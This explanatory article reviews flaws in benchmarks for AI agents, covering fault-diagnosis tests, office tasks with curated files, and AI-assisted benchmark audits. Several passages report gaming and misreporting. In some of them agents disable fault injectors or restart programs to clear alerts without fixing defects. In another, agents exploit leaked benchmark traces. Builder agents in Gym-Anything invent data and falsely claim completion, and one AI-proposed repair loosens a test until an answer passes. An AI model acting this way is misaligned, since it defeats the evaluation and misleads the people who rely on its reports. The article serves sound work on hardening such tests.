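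Fang and colleagues compared SimpleRCA with the published results of leading methods on four benchmarks. The table shows how often each method's first guess was right. Nezha and Eadro are each the name of both a dataset and a method.

| Test data | Leading method | Its accuracy | SimpleRCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCAEval (average of six sets) | BARO | 24% | 58% |
| Nezha, ticket-booking site | Nezha | 87% | 93% |
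| Nezha, online shop | Nezha | 93% | 91% |
| Eadro, ticket-booking site | Eadro | 99% | 81% |
| Eadro, social network | Eadro | 97% | 83% |
| AIOps-2021 | ART | 72% | 63% |

The RCAEval comparison favors the simple rule because BARO uses only metrics, while three of the six sets consist of source-code bugs, which often show up mainly in logs. On the other hand, Fang and colleagues attribute Eadro's lead largely to overlap between its training and test cases.

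To find out why the tests were so easy, they sorted 737 cases by which services showed strong symptoms, such as a relevant metric at more than twice its normal average. In 68% of cases, only the broken service had strong symptoms. In 18%, no service did, and in the remaining 14%, the symptoms were stronger elsewhere.

On six of the eleven sets, SimpleRCA's accuracy equals, to the percentage point, the share of cases in which only the broken service stood out. On Nezha's ticket-booking site, for example, both are 93%. This fits the explanation well, but the agreement is partly built in, because the rule and the sorting both depend on which services cross a threshold.

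The systems also had little traffic through which a fault could spread. Nezha's ticket-booking site handled about one request every eight seconds.

### A harder set of failures

Fang and colleagues then built a new test on a version of the ticket-booking site with 50 services. They generated more varied traffic, injected 9,152 faults of 31 types, and kept only the cases where users' requests failed or slowed down measurably. That left 1,430 cases. The other 84% of the injections had no visible effect on users.

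Almost none of the processor and memory overloads passed this check. If the stress was too mild, the service ran normally, and if it was too strong, the operating system stopped the stress program. Some other faults were in code that the simulated customers never used. Without such a check, a benchmark can include "failures" in which nothing failed, and a method can still name the right service by spotting an unusual processor reading.

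On the new cases, 11 published methods ranked the right service first 21% of the time on average. The best, MicroRCA, scored 37%. Eadro, which had scored 97% and 99% on its own data, scored 16%, and SimpleRCA scored 28%.

The drop is good evidence that the old scores overstated what the methods could do. It is weaker evidence that the new test rewards better reasoning, because SimpleRCA still beat seven of the 11 methods. Three of those seven needed training data, so they were tested on only a fifth of the cases. SimpleRCA also had the right service among its first five guesses 80% of the time, more than any other method.

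### The simplest rule as a floor

The same check works for other benchmarks. Before evaluating a complex method, testers can run the simplest rule a practitioner would try on the same data and treat its score as the minimum to beat. Unlike a null agent, which measures the score for doing nothing, a simple rule shows how many cases take no more than a quick look at the data.

Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, had already done this for anomaly detection, the task of finding the moment in a series of measurements when something goes wrong. They called a problem trivial if a single line of basic MATLAB code could solve it. They solved 316 of the 367 series in a popular Yahoo benchmark, or 86%, with variants of one test:

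|*x*<sub>*t*</sub> − *x*<sub>*t*−1</sub>| > *u m*<sub>*t*</sub> + *c s*<sub>*t*</sub> + *b*

Here *x*<sub>*t*</sub> is the measurement at time *t*, and *m*<sub>*t*</sub> and *s*<sub>*t*</sub> are the mean and standard deviation of the jumps between consecutive measurements near *t*. The test flags unusually large jumps. The constants are *u*, *c* and *b*, and *b* alone was enough for 193 of the series.

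One line of code is still not a good detector, because Wu and Keogh searched for constants that worked on each series separately, which requires knowing the right answers. They also stress that a method tested on easy data may still be useful. They compare the result to a line of code that tells two species of mosquito apart in photographs. People would suspect that one species' pictures were in colour and the other's in black and white, rather than think that the code recognised insects.

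Replacing a flawed benchmark can introduce a new unrealistic feature. Many anomalies in Yahoo's benchmark came near the end of a series, so always choosing the last point had an excellent chance of being right. Wu and Keogh recommended including exactly one anomaly in each new test series. *PaAno* (2026), a paper on a newer detection method, lists the one-anomaly rule among the unrealistic features of common benchmarks and instead uses a corrected collection called TSB-AD.

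Testers should try more than one simple rule, because each exploits a different weakness. Buljić (2026), in *Does Graph Structure Earn Its Place in Microservice Root-Cause Analysis?*, tried two on 375 RCAEval cases. The first ignores the telemetry and only lists the services that were at fault in the training cases. RCAEval has faults in only five services per system, out of the 12 to 70 that appear in the data. The faulty service was therefore among this rule's first five guesses 99.7% of the time. The second rule picks the service with the largest change, up or down, relative to its usual variation.

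Each score in the table is the average of five numbers: how often the broken service was the first guess, among the first two guesses, and so on up to the first five.

| Method | Systems seen in training | Unseen systems |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| List of earlier culprits | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Largest change | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Neural network | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Neural network with a map of connected services | 0.87 | 0.61 |

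On familiar systems, the best network scores 0.73 higher than a random order but only 0.07 higher than the largest-change rule. On unseen systems, both networks score lower than that rule. Buljić suggests that the networks had partly learned which services the benchmark's makers break, though three systems are too few to confirm this. Even 0.49 understates how much a list of the five targets helps, since putting the five names in random order would score 0.6 on average.

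A fair comparison gives the simple rule the same help as the methods it is compared with. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) tested a rule that picks the largest anomaly. When they specified which type of metric to examine, the rule ranked the right component in its top three in 64.3% of cases, better than four methods that infer cause and effect. Without that information, it did so in 14.3% of cases, close to chance.

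### What agents can find besides the fault

Language-model agents can search all the telemetry, including anything the benchmark's makers left there by accident. A fault-injection tool may appear in the logs or the list of running programs, which can reveal the answer. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, removed such traces when they combined eight public datasets into the RCAtlas benchmark. Their results don't show how much the traces would have helped agents.

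In a live test, where the agent works on a running system, it can also undo the fault by switching off the tool that injected it. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *SREGym* that in two earlier benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, the injection tool ran as a program that the agent could identify and disable. In 8 of ITBench's 18 repair tasks, an agent could also pass by repeatedly restarting programs, which cleared the alert without fixing the defect. SREGym hides the injection tool and plants defects that need a repair, such as a wrong port number.

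An agent can also benefit from knowing which services a benchmark's makers tend to break. If it knows RCAEval's five targets, a random guess among them is right 20% of the time, compared with 3.45% for a random guess among all the candidates in a typical RCAtlas case. Bi and colleagues told Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, not to try to identify the source dataset.

With these precautions, agents that could plan their own investigation still did far better than the simple rules. On 90 cases, Codex named the broken service first 77% of the time, compared with 39% for NSigma, which ranks metrics by how far they rise, and 33% for SimpleRCA. Five published agents whose procedure was partly fixed in advance scored 16–53%, and two of them did worse than both rules. A language model's lead over NSigma also depended on the type of fault. In 34 cases of exhausted resources, NSigma scored 62% and GPT-6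 Luna, a mid-tier model, scored 65% in a single call. In 33 cases of errors, outages, and configuration or network faults, NSigma scored 15%, while Luna scored 67% when it could investigate over several steps.

In one of the 90 cases, a routing mistake cut off a shop's inventory service. Its traffic soon fell from about 1,450 requests a minute to none, but it logged no errors. The error rate of the cart service, which depends on it, rose from 1.7% to 32.5%. Because NSigma detects rises, it ranked the inventory service's request count 372nd out of 373 metrics. An agent that wrote its own database queries found the cart service's log lines about refused connections, checked the inventory service's traffic, and named the right service. A rule that counted falls as well as rises, like Buljić's, might have found it too.

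A correct answer may be a lucky guess. *DataTrace* (2026) cites a finding from another benchmark, OpenRCA 2.0, that many correct identifications were not grounded in the evidence. A successful repair doesn't prove that the agent understood the fault either. Clark and colleagues asked agents for both a diagnosis and a repair, and 22–62% of the runs with a wrong diagnosis still ended in a working system, depending on the agent and conditions.

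### Cases with no evidence to find

A low score doesn't prove that a test is realistic, because some cases contain no evidence of the fault. Bi and colleagues screened 542 published cases for RCAtlas and kept 348. In 56 cases, neither a language model nor an automatic check could detect any sign of the fault. In another 69, the system was already behaving abnormally before the fault or had another fault nearby. Other cases had incomplete data or contradictory labels.

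Cases without evidence put a ceiling on scores. If they make up a share *u* of the benchmark, and a guess is right with probability *g*, even a perfect method can expect to score at most

1 − *u*(1 − *g*)

If a tenth of the cases contain no evidence and one guess in five succeeds, the maximum expected score is 92%. A model that helps screen out these cases may also reject some that contain evidence but are too hard for it.

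Fang and colleagues' rebuilt set has a related problem. Their check ensures that users would notice the failure, but not that the telemetry points to its source. Almost every method failed completely on two types of fault, one affecting address lookups and the other the system clock. Fang and colleagues suggest that the data may not contain enough information to diagnose these faults. They also included faults in unmonitored components such as databases, because real monitoring has gaps. In those cases, the best answer may be that the cause can't be determined from the data, but the scoring gives no credit for saying so.

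The same doubt applies to one of SREGym's hardest problems, which simulates a failing disk. In every run, the two agents that Clark and colleagues examined blamed the application and never proposed checking the disk. Checking might not have helped. The benchmark simulates the fault by making some read requests fail, so a tool that inspects the disk itself might have found it healthy.

Evidence can also disappear when a program loads the data. RCAEval's column names vary, and Buljić found that a program looking for only one set of names finds nothing in 250 of the 375 cases. The program then fills the gaps with zeros and appears to work.

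To tell hard cases from impossible ones, Gopal and Krishnan gave a language model the correct cause of each failure and asked it to build a chain of evidence to that cause. If their original agent had missed the cause and the model found no such chain, they attributed the miss to the data instead of the agent's reasoning. This probably undercounts the impossible cases, because a model given the answer can build a chain to it even when the evidence alone would not identify that cause.

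Trying a second simple rule can also reveal evidence that the first one missed. In *Where Root Cause Analysis Fails*, Muhammad, Pham and colleagues (2026) compared RCAEval with faults in water systems and in a building's heating and ventilation. When they ranked signals by size of increase, the true cause was among the first 15 in 98–100% of the microservice cases but only 35–64% of the others. In 43 of the 53 misses, the cause's own signal switched state, fell or stayed the same. When they reserved some places on the list for signals that changed early or switched state, the share of water-treatment cases with the cause in the first ten rose from 44% to 61%.

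## Office tasks where the test's author had already picked out the relevant files

Tests of office work often give the agent a folder that contains little besides the relevant files. This makes the files even easier to find than the broken service in many fault-diagnosis tests, which stood out from the services around it. For example, an expert who writes a task about a supplier dispute also picks out the contract and emails needed to settle it. The agent never has to look for them, although a real employee would.

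In *Workspace-Bench 1.0*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) criticize several benchmarks, including GDPval, a set of professional tasks, for giving agents the relevant files. They built five simulated workspaces, with 20,476 files in total, where agents had to find the files themselves. The best agent met only about 60% of the grading criteria. We can't tell from that score how much of the difficulty came from searching, because the tasks also differ from GDPval's in other ways. Measuring the effect of searching requires giving agents the same tasks with and without it.

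### One company, two sets of files

In *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) rebuilt a pharmaceutical company, which they call PharmaCo, from records donated by a real company, after removing identifying details and rewriting the documents. The agent takes the place of one of six employees on a fixed date and can open only the files that employee could have opened. That still leaves hundreds of files, and 775 in some manufacturing and quality-control roles.

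Two experts, each with more than ten years in the industry, wrote eight tasks about events from the company's history, such as a change of supplier. The tasks have 72 grading criteria in total. For every task, each expert also picked the files an agent would need, as benchmark authors usually do. The experts could not edit, rename or summarise anything. They chose 7 to 11 files per task, with a median of nine. In roles where the employee could see 775 files, that was about 1% of them.

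Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol each attempted every task eight times, four times with all the visible files and twice with each expert's selection, for a total of 192 runs. The instructions, criteria and time limits were the same throughout. Two other reviewers had checked beforehand whether the full set of files contained enough evidence for every criterion, and Hua and Lian repaired the one gap found.

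They also recorded whether the agent had read the evidence for each criterion. Seeing a file's name in a list didn't count.

| | All visible files | Expert's selection |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria passed | 68.0% | 76.7% |
| Criteria for which the agent read the evidence | 72.8% | 90.4% |
| Passed after reading the evidence | 84.2% | 82.7% |
| Passed without reading it | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Files and records opened per run, counting repeats | 28.6 | 15.2 |

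The selection made little difference once an agent had found what it needed. If *a* is the share of criteria for which the agent reads the evidence, *p* its pass rate with the evidence and *q* its pass rate without it, the overall pass rate is

*a p* + (1 − *a*) *q*

The rate at which agents found the evidence, *a*, rose from 0.73 with all the files to 0.90 with selected files, while *p* and *q* barely changed. If the agents with all the files had found the evidence as often as the others, their pass rate would have been 0.904 × 0.842 + 0.096 × 0.232, or about 78%, slightly higher than that of the agents with selected files. The curated folder therefore seems to have helped almost entirely by removing the need to search for the relevant files.

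Hua and Lian treat the comparison of *p* as descriptive only. Agents that had to search found the evidence for fewer criteria, and those criteria may have been easier. If so, the extra files may have done some harm despite the similar pass rates. Earlier studies found that irrelevant text makes language models less accurate even when the right information is also present. At PharmaCo, the agents chose which files to open, so they probably never read most of the irrelevant text.

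The number of files also determines whether an agent needs a search strategy. With nine files, the agents' 15 reads per run would have been more than enough to open them all. In a role with 775 files, 28.6 reads cover at most 3.7% of them. An agent that opened that many at random would find a given file about once in 27 runs, and a given pair less than once in 700. An agent that opens every file in alphabetical order is therefore a useful baseline for office tasks, like the agent that refunds the first order in the shop, because if it can read all the files in a run, the test doesn't measure search.

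### Which agents and tasks gained

All three agents did better with the selected files, but not by the same amount.

| Agent | Passed with all files | Passed with selected files | Increase in evidence read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.5% | 85.8% | 12.8 points |
| Grok 4.6 | 65.3% | 78.1% | 17.5 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.7% | 66.7% | 22.3 points |

Claude's lead over Grok shrank from 14.2 points to 7.7. Hua and Lian conclude that Claude owed much of this lead to being better at finding evidence, an advantage that the curated folders removed. GPT-5.6 Sol's access to the evidence improved the most, yet it stayed about 19 points behind Claude, so its main weakness was probably in using what it had read. Someone choosing between these agents would want to know about weaknesses in both finding and using evidence, but a test with curated files would mostly show weaknesses in using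 it.

Pass rates rose on seven of the eight tasks when the agents got the selected files instead of all the files. The largest gain was on the supplier-change audit, where the share of criteria they passed rose from 59.4% to 86.5%. The share for which they had read the evidence rose from 57.4% to 92.6%.

On a task called validation defense, the pass rate fell from 78.7% with all the files to 65.7% with only the files that experts had selected. The agents found the evidence equally often in both conditions, but once they had it, they passed 92.9% of the criteria with all the files and 78.6% with the selection. Hua and Lian suspect that the experts left out related records that would have helped the agents understand the evidence. Selecting files in advance can therefore also make a task harder than the real job.

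The direction of the overall effect is more certain than its size. The estimated gain is 8.7 points, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 15.6, and the interval is approximate because there are only eight tasks. Leaving out any one task gives a gain between 6.4 and 11.8 points. All the tasks come from one company in an industry that produces a lot of long documents, so the effect may be smaller where there is less paperwork. Nobody changed files during a run, whereas colleagues in a real office would. GPT-5.6 Sol graded most of the criteria, including those for its own work, but experts who rechecked 240 grades agreed with 93.8% of them. The study cost about $18,000, mostly for the experts' time, which helps explain why it is so small.

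### How much depends on who picks the files

Switching from one expert's selection to the other's changed the pass rate on the same task by 6.6 points on average. That is about a third of the gap between the best and worst agents when the agents had all the files. Hua and Lian argue that benchmark makers should report how they selected the materials and, if possible, test how scores change when someone else selects them.

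Some of the 6.6 points must be chance, however. In three of the eight tasks, the two experts picked exactly the same files. For one of these, the shelf-life assessment, the published averages imply a pass rate of 66.7% with the first expert's files and 80.0% with the second's. This difference, the largest on any task, can only be random variation. Each figure is based on just six runs. The average also counts every difference as positive, whichever expert's files did better, so chance differences add up instead of cancelling out. Hua and Lian could estimate how much of the 6.6 points is chance by splitting each agent's four runs with the full set of files into two pairs and measuring the difference between the pairs.

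A task about responding to an authority gives clearer evidence that the choice of expert matters. The second expert's first selection left out a document that all 14 criteria depended on. A check before the runs caught the mistake, and the expert added the file. Without that check, the agents would have lost marks for not using a document they never had.

### Starting from a realistic state

*The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) argued for fuller environments before this experiment. It points out that a folder with one useful file is easier to work with than a folder with ten files, some useful and some unrelated, even if the instructions are nearly identical. In its benchmark, Toolathlon, 72 of the 108 tasks start from a prepared state, such as an online course that already has dozens of students.

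Three members of that team later tested the idea in *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026). They took 15 Toolathlon tasks and kept the instructions fixed while a program generated increasing amounts of data around them. They measured the data by the total number of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) an agent would need to read. Each data size had 75 test cases. The table shows how often four of the seven models succeeded.

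| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 96.0% | 84.0% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78.7% | 61.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 60.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 40.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |

Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest score of all seven models at the smallest environment size and the second highest at the largest. Newer models would probably do better at every size, but this change in rank is a good reason not to trust a ranking from a single small environment.

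Part of the decline occurred because most models stopped searching too early above 96,000 tokens, making no more tool calls even though there was more to read. Another part came from added work rather than irrelevant data. In one task, the agent uses course pages and emails to list all the final exams a student must take. When the program adds courses, it can also add exams to that list. The largest environments also exceeded some models' memory limits, and the software then dropped the oldest text.

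*Claw-Anything* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, uses a language model to simulate months of a user's digital life, including irrelevant events such as writing an email and then discarding it. The agents' success rate fell steadily as the share of irrelevant events rose. But the same process also generates the tasks, so tasks with different shares of irrelevant events may also have differed in difficulty for other reasons.

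In *Claw-Anything*, unlike at PharmaCo, the agents' most common failure was finding the relevant information but not acting on it correctly. This may be because a task involves about ten services on average, and the agent often has to make changes in several of them. A fuller environment can therefore add difficulties besides more searching.

### Training on shortened lists

Tidy data can also affect what an agent learns. In *How Complete Must an Environment Be to Train a Capable GUI Agent?* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a small model to operate simulated phone apps. In some versions of the training environment, they cut the records that a task didn't need, such as unrelated alarms or messages, to a maximum of zero, one or two per list, depending on the version. They then tested every version of the model in the original apps, with all the records restored.

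Halfway through training, the models trained on shortened lists had success rates of 45.6–48.8%, compared with 43.4% for the model trained on full lists. By the end they had fallen behind, at 47.3–49.7% compared with 51.6%. They did worse only on the kinds of task they had practised, and about as well as the full-list model on unfamiliar ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the mismatch between the short lists in training and the full lists in the test.

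The differences are small, between 9 and 20 successes out of 465 attempts, and the experiment used only one model and one simulator. Simplification can also help. When Wang and colleagues removed app features that a task didn't need, such as the stopwatch for a task about alarms, the final success rate rose to 56.1%. Training in the full apps had rewarded long detours through unneeded features, which seems to have damaged skills the model had already learned.

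### Why some distractors do no harm

Adding irrelevant material doesn't always lower scores. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 99 tasks about industrial equipment such as chillers. Each model acted as a supervisor that passes questions to specialised helper agents. A second condition added ten helpers that the tasks didn't need, including one that answers questions about leave and benefits and one that only repeats its input.

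| Model | Tasks completed without distractors | With distractors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 46% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45% | 40% |
| Mistral Large | 42% | 40% |
| Llama 3 405B | 41% | 44% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 40% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 41% |

Three models did worse, three did better and one stayed the same. Patel and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 405B may be good at correcting itself when the choice is unclear, but chance is a simpler explanation. With 99 tasks, a score near 45% has a standard error of about 5 points, and no model's score changed by more than that.

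The result is compatible with the large effect at PharmaCo because the distractors in the two cases are very different. A supervisor can quickly read a list of ten extra helpers, and it is unlikely to send a question about a chiller to the one that handles leave. An employee has far more files than that, and an agent often has to open one to find out whether it is relevant. A few of the extra helpers, such as one that summarises sensor data, did resemble the useful ones, but Patel and colleagues didn't test these separately.

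The outdated and duplicate files that *DuMateBench* adds are much easier to confuse with the real files. At the highest noise level, it creates them for up to ten of a task's own files, and some contain conflicting values. Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, scored 1.7 to 20.1 points lower than in the original workspaces. Since the model was the same, the differences must come largely from the software around it. DuMate lost the least, but it may have had an advantage, because its platform supplied the benchmark's tasks and the original workspaces came from its own users' sessions.

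### A test for any file-based task

Designers could check almost any office task with a test based on these experiments. They would keep the task fixed, vary the amount of surrounding data and how closely it resembles the relevant data, and plot the success rate.

Suppose an agent must write to a customer with the current shelf life of a medicine. The answer, 24 months, is in a stability report that the company approved in March. In the first condition, this report is the only file. The other six conditions add 10, 100 or 700 files, which are either unrelated, such as travel claims and canteen menus, or similar, such as last year's report and a rejected draft that gives 36 months. The request and the correct answer stay the same. Each agent attempts the task several times in each condition, and the designers repeat this with enough tasks to distinguish a real decline in success rate from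 chance.

The graph has two lines for each agent. If both stay flat, either the agent searches well or there is a shortcut, such as a file called "current shelf life". If both fall, the amount of data is a problem. If only the line for similar files falls, the agent can find documents on the right subject but can't tell which one is valid. A single score from a nine-file folder would be one point near the left edge.

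The designers should also record whether the agent opened the March report, as Hua and Lian did at PharmaCo. An agent that never opened it needs a better way to search, while one that read it and still wrote "36 months" has a different problem. The success rate alone wouldn't distinguish the two.

The added files must not change the right answer. If the draft was dated April and showed no sign that anyone had rejected it, a careful employee might reasonably trust it over the March report. A person who knows the subject should therefore attempt the task with all the added files present. The distractors should also be hard to identify without reading them. If a program creates all 700 in the same minute, an agent can sort the folder by date and ignore them. Old files from a real workplace avoid this problem, but they are harder to get and may contain private information.

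Some benchmarks already include part of this test. *Context as an Environment* (2026) describes three versions of LongMemEval, which asks questions about a user's past conversations. One version contains only the conversations with the evidence, and the other two include about 50 and 500 conversations for each question. Designers of office benchmarks could do the same with their existing tasks if they have enough realistic files to add.

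### When curated files are the right choice

In real use, people often attach a few documents to a request and ask for a summary or a spreadsheet. *DuMateBench* rebuilt its tasks from real sessions, and the original workspaces include files that users had uploaded themselves. Adding hundreds of extra files to tasks like these would make the test less realistic. Someone like the user, who may forget a file or attach an old version, should pick the files instead of an expert who knows the answer.

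Curated files also make sense when a test is meant to measure what an agent does with the right files once it has them. A bank that wants to know whether an agent can build a financial model from a set of accounts can give it the accounts directly. Removing the search gives a clearer measure of the modelling and makes the test cheaper to run. Privacy is another reason, since a company can clear nine documents for release much more easily than 775. Hua and Lian have not released PharmaCo but published a fictional company instead, so other researchers can only repeat the method on the fictional one.

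If designers have the resources, running each task once with only the relevant files and once with the full set is more informative than choosing one. The first score shows how well the agent works with the right material, and the drop in the second shows how much having to search hurts its performance. An employer whose staff will attach the files can rely on the first score, but one that plans to give an agent access to a shared drive needs the score from the full set.

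A benchmark's name doesn't always tell readers whether agents were given the relevant files or had to find them. Tang and colleagues list OfficeQA Pro among the benchmarks that give agents the files for each task, but *StagedWorkspace* (2026) describes tests on it in which agents had to find one or a few sources among about 697 PDF bulletins. Anyone publishing a score should therefore state how many files the agent could open, how many of them it needed, and who chose them.

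## Auditing whole benchmarks with people and AI models

Testing a benchmark with a null agent or a simple rule only reveals tasks that can be passed by doing nothing or by following that rule. To find faults that nobody has thought of, someone has to read the whole benchmark, including the instructions, data, reference solutions, verifier code and logs of past runs. This takes people a long time, so some benchmark makers now have AI models do much of the reading and then check the models' findings.

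### The repair of Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that an agent carries out on a command line, such as building an old program or repairing a code repository. Before release, its makers looked for ways to cheat and had people and language models review the tasks. Within months, the benchmark still had more than 50 open user reports of faulty tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit that followed and the 28 tasks repaired for version 2.1.

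Three AI agents worked on each task in turn. The first gathered evidence from the task's files, logs of earlier attempts and public complaints. The second looked for a defect, labelled it and proposed a repair. The third challenged that diagnosis and ran the reference solution to see whether it still passed. Human maintainers decided which proposed changes to accept. This review mattered because some proposed repairs hid the symptom without fixing the fault, for example by loosening a text pattern until a particular answer passed.

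The table shows the kinds of defect in the 28 tasks. Some tasks had more than one.

| Kind of defect | Tasks | Share of the 28 |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction and the tests disagreed | 16 | 57% |
| Something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or a web page | 12 | 43% |
| The environment was at fault, for example because it had too little memory | 8 | 29% |

Buchanan and colleagues used two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, as auditors, and the two usually gave a task the same label. Their agreement was 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although two auditors can agree and both be wrong. Measured against the final list of repairs, the workflow had a recall of 71% and a precision of 57%. Those figures correspond to flagging 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 on the list. They probably overstate the workflow's accuracy, because it had helped to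 produce the list.

A test on 34 tasks from another collection, Harbor-Index, was more independent because the collection's makers reviewed every task by hand. The workflow flagged 14 tasks, and the reviewers confirmed 12 of them. The reviewers also found faults the workflow had missed, including a wrong reference answer and a question with two plausible answers.

### Which defects made tasks unfair and which made them easy

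Most of the change in scores came from tasks that had been unfair. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) lists the faults behind many of the repairs. The table shows some of these faults alongside the pass rates that Buchanan and colleagues measured, averaged over all the agents they tested.

| Task | Defect in version 2.0 | Passed in 2.0 | Passed in 2.1 |
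|---|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | Test allowed only one file in the folder, but the instruction didn't mention this | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| caffe-cifar-10 | Test rejected a valid way of building the program | 5.0% | 69.2% |
| sam-cell-seg | Instruction and test disagreed about the format of the program's arguments | 0.0% | 53.3% |
| install-windows-3.11 | Test needed a connection at a location the instruction never gave | 0.0% | 23.3% |
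| fix-git | Leftover installation files made it possible to cheat | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| overfull-hbox | Verifier had no correct answer to compare with | 53.3% | 36.7% |

In the first task, an agent has to write one file that works as both a C program and a Python program. It failed if it left anything else in the folder, such as a compiled copy from its own testing. The pass rates for three tasks in the table and two others rose from 15% or less to over 50%. These five tasks account for 63% of all the change in the 28 pass rates.

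The last two tasks in the table were too easy. The fault in fix-git was a leak, but almost every attempt still passed after it was removed. In overfull-hbox, named after a LaTeX typesetting warning, a broken build left the verifier without a correct answer, so it accepted work that the repaired verifier rejects. Buchanan and colleagues list this as a case of something changing after release, which means a task can become easier without anyone editing it.

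Pass rates rose on 17 of the repaired tasks, fell on ten and stayed the same on one. The published rates seem to be based on 60 attempts each. If so, every fall except the one on overfull-hbox was a difference of one to four attempts, which could easily be chance.

If the other 61 tasks stayed the same, the repairs would raise an average agent's score by about 4 points. Individual agents' scores changed by up to 12 points and their ranks by up to three places, but the overall order hardly changed (the two rankings had a correlation of 0.96). The two weakest agents scored slightly lower on the new version. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so making them fair did little to help agents that could rarely solve them anyway.

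A repair can also make a task too easy. Z.ai, a Chinese AI company, had earlier published its own corrected version of the benchmark. When an instruction didn't match its test, Z.ai rewrote the instruction to describe what the test checks. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the test to accept any correct solution, because describing the test gives the agent part of the answer.

The workflow had the auditor check whether the verifier accepts valid solutions and rejects wrong ones. Buchanan and colleagues filed fix-git under disagreements between the instruction and the tests. Running the reference solution can't reveal that a verifier is too lenient, because a verifier that accepts everything will accept that solution too. Maintainers would also need to run a deliberately wrong solution and confirm that it fails.

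### How an AI auditor examines a task

Wang and colleagues built a more general tool, Auto Benchmark Audit, which needs only a benchmark's name and the addresses of its code and data. One agent downloads the files and records each task's instruction, reference answer and test location. A second agent, Claude Opus 4.7 in the main study, then opens the downloaded files and compares them.

The auditor has two modes. In static mode, it reads only the task's definition. In trajectory mode, it also reads the logs of past attempts and the test output, which can reveal problems that appear only when the task runs. On the benchmarks where Wang and colleagues tried both, static mode rated as major only about half of the major problems that trajectory mode had found.

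A finding is a gap between what the instruction tells the agent and what the tests require. The auditor assigns it to the instruction, the environment or the evaluation, cites the files that show it, explains why it matters and suggests a fix. To judge severity, the auditor considers how five experienced developers would do if given only the instruction. The problem is minor if they could work out what the tests require with some effort, and major if no amount of expertise would help. A task that is clear but very difficult does not count as a problem.

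In static mode, the auditor reported major problems in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and only minor problems in another 15.1%. The audits cost about $0.60 per task, so auditing all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks would cost less than $60.

Human reviewers confirmed most of the findings they checked. The stricter column below counts only findings the reviewer fully agreed with, and the other column also counts partly correct ones.

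| Findings checked | Number | Fully correct | At least partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major, static mode, 12 well-known benchmarks | 56 | 73% | 91% |
| Minor, static mode, same benchmarks | 30 | 63% | 83% |
| Major, trajectory mode, SWE-bench Verified | 25 | 92% | 96% |

The faults the auditor misses are harder to count, because nobody has a complete list. Wang and colleagues tested their auditor on 21 faults that Terminal-Bench's maintainers had fixed, and it found 14 of them, or 17 counting partial matches. The fixes were independent of Wang and colleagues' findings, but another AI auditor had helped the maintainers find faults, so the comparison partly measures whether two AI auditors find the same faults. On lists of known faults in two scientific benchmarks, the auditor fully identified 15 of 24 and 10 of 12.

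The faults the auditor missed include the leftover files in fix-git, the only one of the 21 described as making cheating possible. One miss doesn't establish a pattern, but the auditor's main test does make it less likely to flag tasks that are too easy. Its instructions define a faulty task as one where most of the five developers would write solutions that the tests reject. A task that passes everyone would pass all five developers, so it doesn't meet that definition.

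The instructions do mention tests that accept wrong answers, and the auditor can find them. One task in Toolathlon, the benchmark of office and web tasks, asks for three researchers who work in a particular field and could suit a job seeker in Hong Kong. The auditor found that the verifier checks only two of the three names. Any researcher called Lei Zhang would count as the first, wherever they work. The human reviewer partly agreed with this finding.

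The effect on scores also suggests that the auditor mostly finds unfair or unclear tasks. When Wang and colleagues removed the flagged tasks from five benchmarks, the average score rose on all five, by nearly 10 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Removing tasks that nearly every agent passes would have lowered the average.

An auditor that reads files may also miss faults in tools. In static mode, the auditor reported no major problem in 114 of τ²-bench's phone-company tasks, but Bellibatlu and colleagues found a tool in that setting that sells data to suspended lines.

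### Checking that data is real, relevant and large enough

AI models also build test environments, which makes placeholder data more common. *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) had agents install 200 programs, load data into them and write over 12,000 tasks. Without supervision, the agents often used invented data or said they had finished when they hadn't. A second agent therefore audited each environment and sent its criticisms back to the agent that built it.

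The auditor's checklist contains an explicit standard for data, with three parts:

- It must be real, not invented or generated.
- It must match the task's description. If the task mentions a particular film, for instance, that film must be the one that is open.
- It must be challenging enough, which rules out a few spreadsheet rows or a very small database.

The checklist also tells the auditor to ignore comments in the code, because they may be misleading, and to prefer screenshots to written claims.

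The auditor applied all this to an environment for Wireshark, a program for examining network traffic. The environment used five recordings from Wireshark's own sample collection, so the data was real and matched the tasks. But the recordings contained only 35 to 92 packets, the small units in which computers send data. One task was to identify the machine that had sent the most bytes, and the recording contained only two machines, so a guess would be right half the time. Another was to count the requests of a certain type, and the instruction gave the correct answer, 19, as an example of the format.

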